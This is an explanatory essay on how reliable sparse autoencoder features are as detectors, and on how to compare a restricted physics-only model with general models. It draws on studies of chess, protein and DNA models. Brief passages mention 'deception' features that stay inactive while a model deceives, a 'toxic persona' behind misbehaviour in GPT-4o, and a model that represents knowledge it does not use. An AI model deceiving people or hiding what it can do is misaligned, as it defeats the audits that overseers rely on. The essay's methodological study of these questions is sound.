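A feature can fail as a detector by being active when the concept is absent or inactive when the concept is present. Specificity measures the first kind of failure and sensitivity the second. They are the same as the precision and recall that make up the F1 score.

Suppose that 1,000 comments in a large collection express loneliness, and that a "loneliness" feature is active on 200 comments, 180 of which are among those 1,000. Its specificity is 90% (180 of 200), but its sensitivity is only 18% (180 of 1,000). The catalogue entry would look excellent because it shows examples only from the 200 comments on which the feature is active, and leaves out the 820 comments expressing loneliness that the feature missed.

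Templeton and colleagues tested specificity much more thoroughly than sensitivity. Claude 3 Opus graded four features, which fitted their labels less well at low activations than at high ones. This may be because the model uses low activations to represent related ideas or uncertainty, or because the dictionary separates features imperfectly. The researchers chose these four because their subjects, such as a bridge and tourist attractions, are easy to judge, so the results don't show how specific a feature for inner conflict or flattery is.

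The researchers found sensitivity difficult to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through Claude in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every one. However, the bridge is an unusually easy case because it has a name in every language.

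Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that could cover thousands of features. They applied it to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 1 million features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

1. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it was active.
2. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, without showing it the feature's label.
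3. They ran the new texts through Gemma and counted how many activated the feature.

Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with very good interpretability scores, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. Interpretability and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24, so a clear label is a poor guide to how many cases a feature will miss.

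The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare some of them with the originals. The reviewers rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples. The low scores therefore seem to be caused by the features rather than by poor imitations.

The figure of 6% is probably too low for the whole dictionary. Before testing, the researchers excluded 79% of the sampled features because these were rarely active or stopped being active when the text was cut to about 20 tokens. A feature for a hidden motive or a wish for solitude may well need more context than that. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, although these are the most likely to include rare concepts.

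One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S. It should be active on "short", but the dictionary can use fewer active features if its feature for "short" also includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The general feature then stays inactive on that word. Similarly, a general sadness feature might be inactive on a eulogy because a narrower feature for bereavement includes part of the sadness direction.

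Low sensitivity is particularly serious in a safety audit, where people may take an inactive feature as reassurance. In 2025, researchers reported that features labelled "deception" can stay inactive while a model deceives.

### What labels leave out

Another weakness of automated labels is that they describe the texts on which a feature is active, not what the feature does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examined the features' directions instead. It tested whether the ten tokens each feature promotes most were similar in spelling and meaning, and whether the feature's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% of those in the 9B model passed all the tests.

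The share of wrong labels may be lower than three-quarters. Liu and Deng chose the pass marks themselves, and a feature for people biding their time could easily fail because no family of similarly spelled words expresses that idea. But a labelling model will describe any feature it receives, even one that mainly affects which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. One of the Gemma features with an emotional label, for example, mostly promotes punctuation.

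The tests predict features' effects on the model. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers zeroed features that had passed and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, the change was larger for the feature that had passed than for a comparable one that had failed.

Searching for a concept and labelling a feature can also give different answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three features are active on every picture of a tiger, but one of them is also active on every picture of a car. Somebody looking for a tiger feature could reasonably pick that one, but its label should be "tigers and cars". Templeton and colleagues found many of their social features by starting from a prompt about a topic, so they could have made this mistake, though they also read examples for each feature they displayed. None of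 these studies gives an overall error rate for labels, which would require people to check a random sample of features on new text.

### Features that split and merge

The San Francisco feature splits into eleven narrower features in the largest Claude dictionary. Leask and colleagues showed that features also merge. They describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle".

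The sparsity penalty is lower for the second arrangement. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1 on a particular picture. With separate features, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing midway between them produces the same activations with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). This reduces the penalty by about 30%, even though the combined feature adds no information about colours or shapes.

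Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the directions in the first to see whether real features are combinations of this kind. The second dictionary used 2,304 features to rebuild the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features, with about four active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby included sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

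The second dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the remaining 45% may include whatever is unique to Einstein. But the experiment is good evidence that a large dictionary's features are not basic units. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

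### Differences between training runs

Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features, because training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

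Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the problem feature by feature. They made 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each for one layer of GPT-2 and took one as the reference. A feature reappears in another dictionary if that dictionary contains a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. If feature *i* reappears in *X*ᵢ of the other 95 dictionaries, its estimated probability of reappearing is

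$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features. Their labels tended to describe spelling or punctuation, while labels of stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings. A feature for a general idea such as sadness is therefore more likely to be stable than one for a fragment of a word.

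Unstable features are not just noise, either. Together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides the region differently. Suppose one run finds three features with these directions:

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

Another run might find these instead:

$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right)$$

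Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so by the rule above none of the three would count as reappearing. If something similar happened with anger, disgust and contempt, one dictionary might have a feature for each emotion while another had three blends of them with quite different labels.

The gap between 30% and 75% probably has several causes, since the two studies used different models and took activations from different parts of them. Dictionary size may also matter, because larger dictionaries contain more features for rare things. Barez and colleagues report that rare or context-dependent features vary most between runs. They also report that often less than 50% of features stay the same, though broader groups of related features may be more consistent.

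It is hard to say how this applies to Claude 3 Sonnet. Its dictionaries are far larger than any of these, which suggests less stability, but they were trained with a penalty on feature strength, and Paulo and Belrose found that design more stable than ones that keep a fixed number of features active. Templeton and colleagues describe only one dictionary of each size, so nobody outside Anthropic can check which of their features would reappear. Good performance on other measures doesn't settle the matter. As *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts it in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

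### Dictionaries of models that have learned nothing

A more basic check is to make a dictionary for a model with random weights. Such a model hasn't been trained, so it can't represent sadness, flattery or anything else it would have to learn from text. If its features still get good labels and high scores, labels and scores alone are not evidence that a trained model has learned those concepts.

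*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise cite work in which dictionaries for randomly initialised models produced plausible automatic explanations.

This is probably because a random model still gives each word its own pattern of numbers. A dictionary can have a feature for the pattern of "sad", and every text that activates it will contain that word. A labelling model would then label the feature "expressions of sadness" and score well when predicting where it will be active. The untrained model only preserves structure that is already in the text.

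The most convincing social features are those that do something a random model could not. Claude's sadness feature is one, because Claude uses it to infer the mood of a man who never says he is sad. The early-layer sadness feature in Gemma may not qualify, since it could be responding mostly to the word itself. Making a dictionary for a randomised copy of Gemma and looking for a similar feature would show how much the original feature depends on Gemma's training.

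### Discovering concepts and measuring them

These weaknesses matter less if the aim is to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference in aim explains why studies of dictionaries seem to contradict each other. The researchers who got poor results began with a concept and used the dictionary to detect it or to steer the model towards it, whereas those who got good results used the dictionary to find concepts they had not specified in advance.

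The poor results come from large tests. One used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers that used dictionary features did no better than classifiers that used Gemma 2 9B's activations directly, even when examples were scarce or some were mislabelled. In another test, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than features did. Asking the model to include a concept also worked better than steering it with features. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give dictionaries lower priority, but it later released Gemma Scope 2.

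Peng and colleagues think the detection results are unsurprising. A dictionary rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so its features hold less information than the activations do. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples of it and train a classifier directly on the activations. Barez and colleagues also suggest that such methods may be more reliable for specific concepts.

However, researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a classifier for it, while a dictionary can reveal concepts they hadn't thought to look for. One study of news headlines used a dictionary to find which concepts predict how much attention a headline gets. "Surprise" is a familiar concept, but a researcher might not have known in advance that it was one of them. Few people would have trained a classifier for ghosts or insincere "I'm fine" replies before asking Claude how it feels, and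 researchers looking for the causes of misbehaviour in GPT-4o found a "toxic persona" that nobody had specified.

The distinction is not absolute. Peng and colleagues acknowledge increasingly good results for known concepts, and in the study of how models recognise emotions, features did better than simple vectors on the main dataset. But the argument fits the errors that dictionaries make. A feature that misses 40% of cases of flattery can still show that a model represents flattery, and researchers can then check this with other methods. Using the same feature to measure how often the model encounters flattery would give a badly wrong estimate, and the lack of such a feature in a dictionary would not show that the model has no concept of flattery.

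### Why counting social features does not measure richness

Counting a dictionary's features for emotions, relationships and motives is not a reliable way to measure how richly a model represents people, because the count can differ greatly between dictionaries of the same model. Suppose a model represents four emotions and five kinds of relationship. One dictionary might describe these with nine features, one for each, and another with twenty, one for each combination of emotion and relationship, such as "anger at a parent" or "fear of a boss".

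The share of features that are social, like their number, can change with the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries have features for rarer concepts, and there are many thousands of obscure towns, chemicals and software libraries but far fewer common words for emotions. The share of emotion features could therefore fall as a dictionary grows, unless enough of them split into narrower ones. The share also depends on the text used to make the dictionary and on labels that nobody has checked.

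Even within a single dictionary, having more features for something doesn't mean the model is better at recognising it. In the study of emotion recognition, the models had about twice as many features for disgust as for fear, but they were much worse at recognising disgust.

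## Comparing a restricted model with these catalogues

Suppose a developer trains a language model only on physics text, makes a dictionary for it, and searches the labels for words such as "sadness" and "flattery". How the number of matches compares with a published catalogue would depend mostly on which text the developer used to make the dictionary, so the comparison would be weak evidence that the model represents people less than a general model does.

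A dictionary made with physics text will probably have no sadness feature, even if the model has a concept of sadness. Physics articles rarely mention grief, and by the frequency rule for Claude's dictionaries, a concept that rare is unlikely to have its own feature. Even Claude would probably seem to lack the concept if Anthropic had used only physics text. In examples that Peng and colleagues collected, a dictionary made with news headlines has features for protests, cats and Hollywood, while one made with speeches in the US Congress has features for postal reform, the national debt and North Dakota.

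General text can cause the opposite error. Even if the physics model was never trained on novels, its dictionary could have a feature labelled "expressions of sadness" that only tracks the word "sad". A dictionary for a model with random weights can have such a feature too.

### Controls for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, the developer needs a general model with the same design, size and amount of training text as the physics model. Claude 3 Sonnet would be a poor choice, because any difference might come from its size or its training as an assistant. The developer should make both dictionaries from the same mixture of physics and general text, with the same number of features, and repeat this with several seeds.

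Matching the layers is harder. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a dictionary for Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute. The company tried several layers and found the most interesting features at layer 26 of 32, later than in its dictionaries for language models. Goodfire suggests that a model with so few tokens, mainly the four letters of DNA, may need fewer layers at the end to choose the next one. A physics model might also represent its most abstract concepts at an unusual depth, so the developer should make dictionaries at several matching depths and also compare each model's best layer.

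Counting labels is unreliable, so the comparison also needs a fixed list of concepts, and the published catalogues are a good source. For each concept, such as wanting to be alone, being tricked or talking to a machine, the developer could write texts that convey it without naming it, along with similar texts that don't convey it. The list should also include concepts from elsewhere, such as the emotions that psychologists study, because a list drawn only from catalogues would leave out concepts that no dictionary has captured.

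Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used fixed lists to test dictionaries for two small models, one trained on chess games and one on Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. The chess list has 768 concepts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each concept *g* in a list *G*, the researchers found the feature *i* that detects it best. They defined the dictionary's coverage as the average of these best scores:

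$$C = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i F_1(i,g)$$

The dictionaries were compared with a lower and an upper baseline. The lower baseline was a dictionary for a copy of the model with random weights. The upper baseline came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to detect each concept directly.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
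|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random model affects the comparison more than one might expect. On coverage alone, the Othello dictionary seems slightly better than the chess one. But we can also calculate how far each dictionary gets from the random model's score towards the probes' score:

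$$\frac{C_{\text{dictionary}}-C_{\text{random}}}{C_{\text{probe}}-C_{\text{random}}}$$

The ratio is 0.37/0.87, or 43%, for chess and 0.25/0.72, or 35%, for Othello, so the order reverses. The order of a physics model and a general model could reverse in the same way if their random copies had different scores, for instance because the two models split words into tokens differently.

The board reconstruction scores measure how well the whole board can be worked out from all the features that are highly precise for some square. They are much higher than the coverage scores because a feature for a common arrangement of pieces reliably indicates what is on several squares, even though it detects the state of any one of them poorly. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of an Othello model, also separates these two measures. Similarly, a dictionary could have no feature for bereavement and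 still reveal it through features for death, family and crying.

In the chess results, dictionaries with 8,192 features did better on these measures than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity.

Among thousands of features, some will also match a concept by chance, so the developer should choose features on one set of texts and score them on another. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used the same data to choose and display its DNA features, and so treats the matches only as candidates.

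### An invented example with 100 social concepts

All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer has a general model, a physics model and a copy of the physics model with random weights, and makes a dictionary for each. For each of 100 social concepts, there are 200 short texts, half of which convey the concept. The developer then takes three steps:

1. Look for a feature with an F1 score of at least 0.8 on texts that played no part in the search. A feature active on every text would score 0.67, so the threshold has to be well above that.
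2. If there is one, set it to zero and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the rest of each text. Count the feature as used if the damage is clearly greater than from removing random features that are equally active.
3. If there is no such feature, train a linear probe for the concept and apply the same threshold of 0.8.

| Outcome | General model | Physics model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
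| Feature present and used | 55 | 6 | 0 |
| Feature present but unused | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| No feature, but a probe detects the concept | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| No sign of the concept | 10 | 60 | 80 |

By feature count alone, the general model has 70 and the physics model has 24, so the general model seems to have about three times as many. If the developer had made the physics model's dictionary from physics text, it might have contained only two of the features, and the general model would have seemed to have 35 times as many.

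The random model can't understand any of the concepts, yet a feature or probe detects 20 of them. The texts for those 20 must contain words that give the concept away, so the developer should rewrite the texts or leave those concepts out. If both trained models also detect all 20, leaving them out reduces the number of detected concepts from 90 to 70 for the general model and from 40 to 20 for the physics model.

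The developer could fairly claim that the physics model uses far fewer social concepts than the general model, but not that it represents nothing about people. Some features that seem unused may still matter, since ablation can understate a feature's importance.

It also matters which six concepts the physics model uses. They might be doubt, disagreement, expertise, giving credit, teaching a beginner and persuading a reader, all of which occur in physics papers and textbooks. A restricted model is partly meant to make people's approval better evidence that a design is good, so a feature for persuading readers could be a serious problem even if the model lacked the other 99 concepts.

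The same method could test how a model represents itself, using a list of concepts such as being a machine, being in a test and not knowing an answer. The texts would need to include conversations, and the developer should compare models of the same type, base or chat. Removing text about AI from the training data might not remove every concept on this list. For example, Gemma has features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and a physics model could easily have similar features for real and invented particles.

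### Unused knowledge

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it isn't safe to ignore a concept that a model represents but doesn't use. The paper studies Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a human player with a given rating would make. Changing the rating changes the model's play but not its weights. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones.

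They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. If Maia-2 played badly at low ratings because it did not represent such threats, the probes should have been less accurate at those ratings. But their accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Maia-2 therefore represented the concepts at every rating and differed only in how it used them.

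| Condition for ratings below 1200 | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| No change | 14.4% |
| Random dictionary features amplified | 16.3% |
| Dictionary features for the relevant concept amplified | 42.7% |
| Output layer retrained for the relevant concept | 82.8% |

Further training of the output layer, which contains only 8.2% of the model's parameters, was enough to make Maia-2 act on information it had been ignoring. Other unused concepts may be harder to revive, because Maia-2 already used these ones when imitating stronger players, and the researchers trained the output layer on the model's own best answers. A physics model, for example, might have only a pattern for the word "sad" and be unable to predict what a sad person would do.

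Even so, a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model should repeat the tests after a little training on ordinary text about people. If unused concepts quickly become useful, the restriction was weaker than it seemed. Testing only the model's behaviour isn't enough either, because the Maia-2 result shows that a model can perform badly on a task while representing most of the information it needs.

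### Models of proteins and DNA

The most extreme restricted models learn from data that contains no words. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, made dictionaries for a small version of ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. Each of its six layers has a dictionary of 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with expert annotations. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, covering 143 concepts in total, such as binding sites and structural motifs. At most 46 individual neurons in any layer had a clear match, covering 15 concepts.

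When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and made new dictionaries, none of the features matched these biological concepts, but hundreds responded to particular amino acids. These amino acid features are equivalent to a language model feature that responds only to the word "sad".

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports labels for all 16,384 features of a newer protein dictionary. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features), places where other molecules bind (2,984) and domains, which are distinct sections of a protein (2,254). GPT-5 agents wrote the labels as biological descriptions, so a search for social labels would find none regardless of how the features behaved.

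Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, and its public dictionary has 32,768 features. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* lists features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where proteins bind to DNA, for protein structure, and for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. A smaller model, HyenaDNA, was trained only on the human reference genome, so its data came from humans but did not describe what anyone thinks or feels. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares HyenaDNA's features with known protein-binding sites.

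A feature for flattery would be very surprising in a protein or DNA model. Knowing about flattery doesn't help to predict the next amino acid or DNA letter, so training doesn't encourage a model to represent it. Nobody can test for such a feature either, because these models can't read sentences about flattery. We can therefore assume without searching that they have no social features, but this is little help in estimating how few a model trained on physics text could have.

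These dictionaries are more useful for deciding how to score features. One of Simon and Zou's features is active at two positions in a family of enzymes. It was never active in the wrong place, but its recall was only 0.011 because the relevant part of each enzyme is hundreds of amino acids long. Scoring it by enzyme instead of by amino acid raised its recall to 1. A flattery feature might likewise be active on only one word of a long speech, so the developer should score it by passage instead of by token.

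Feature labels are no more dependable for DNA models than for text models. *LAMBDA*, a set of tests for DNA models, checked Evo 2's prophage feature on new genomes. In some genomes the feature was active almost exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. It scored 0.636 as a detector, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

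### What a chess model learns about its players

Chess transcripts are a better comparison for physics text because people produce them, even though they contain only moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model from random weights to predict the next character in 16 million games between human players. The model's vocabulary had 32 characters.

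Karvonen then trained a probe to tell from the model's activations whether the player with the white pieces was weak (rated below 1550) or strong (above 2050). The probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on a copy of the model with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so the moves alone reveal a good deal about the player, and training the model added about 21 percentage points.

The model also uses this information. Karvonen steered it with a vector made by contrasting 2,000 games by strong players with 2,000 by weak ones, and with a similar vector taken from the probe. In games that began with 20 random moves, steering towards strong play raised the model's win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%, and steering towards weak play lowered it to 5.9%.

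A player's earlier moves help to predict later ones only because the same player, with the same ability, makes both. The model has therefore learned a lasting trait of the player, not just the quality of the moves, although its training text never described that trait. By contrast, the Othello model in Karvonen and colleagues' study had no players' abilities to learn, because it was trained on randomly chosen legal moves.

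A developer who restricts a model by removing text about people, including every biography and acknowledgement, could still end up with a model that represents the kind of person who is writing. Physics papers, for example, have authors who differ in expertise, confidence and native language, and all of these traits help to predict what they write next. A list of emotions and relationships would not include these traits.

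Filtering can still remove some abilities. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data, and the model is close to random at completing proteins from human viruses. This result covers only the model's output, and the Maia-2 experiments show why its activations would be worth testing too. Information about people would probably be harder to filter out than a set of viruses, because it is spread through nearly everything people write.

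### Whether a dictionary baseline is worth making

There is a good argument for leaving dictionaries out of this comparison. In chess, linear probes detected the listed concepts far better than individual features did, and they take fewer resources than making several dictionaries for each model. Finding a social feature doesn't necessarily help the developer remove it either, since Peng and colleagues list an attempt to remove biosecurity-related knowledge among the poor results for dictionaries.

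A probe learns from labelled examples and can pick up any clue that separates them. The probe for player strength was right more than two-thirds of the time even on a random model. Probes therefore need the same random-model control as dictionaries, and neither method shows that the model uses what it represents.

The main argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts missing from the list. Fewer than 20% of the features in Simon and Zou's dictionaries matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and some of the apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. For example, one feature marked a known type of motif in a protein where Swiss-Prot had not annotated it, and another database confirmed that the motif was there. A dictionary for a physics model might similarly reveal concepts the developer had not thought to list, such as papers by beginners or passages written to satisfy a sceptical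 referee.

I expect the best comparison to use probes and tests of use for the measurements, and dictionaries for ideas about what else to measure.
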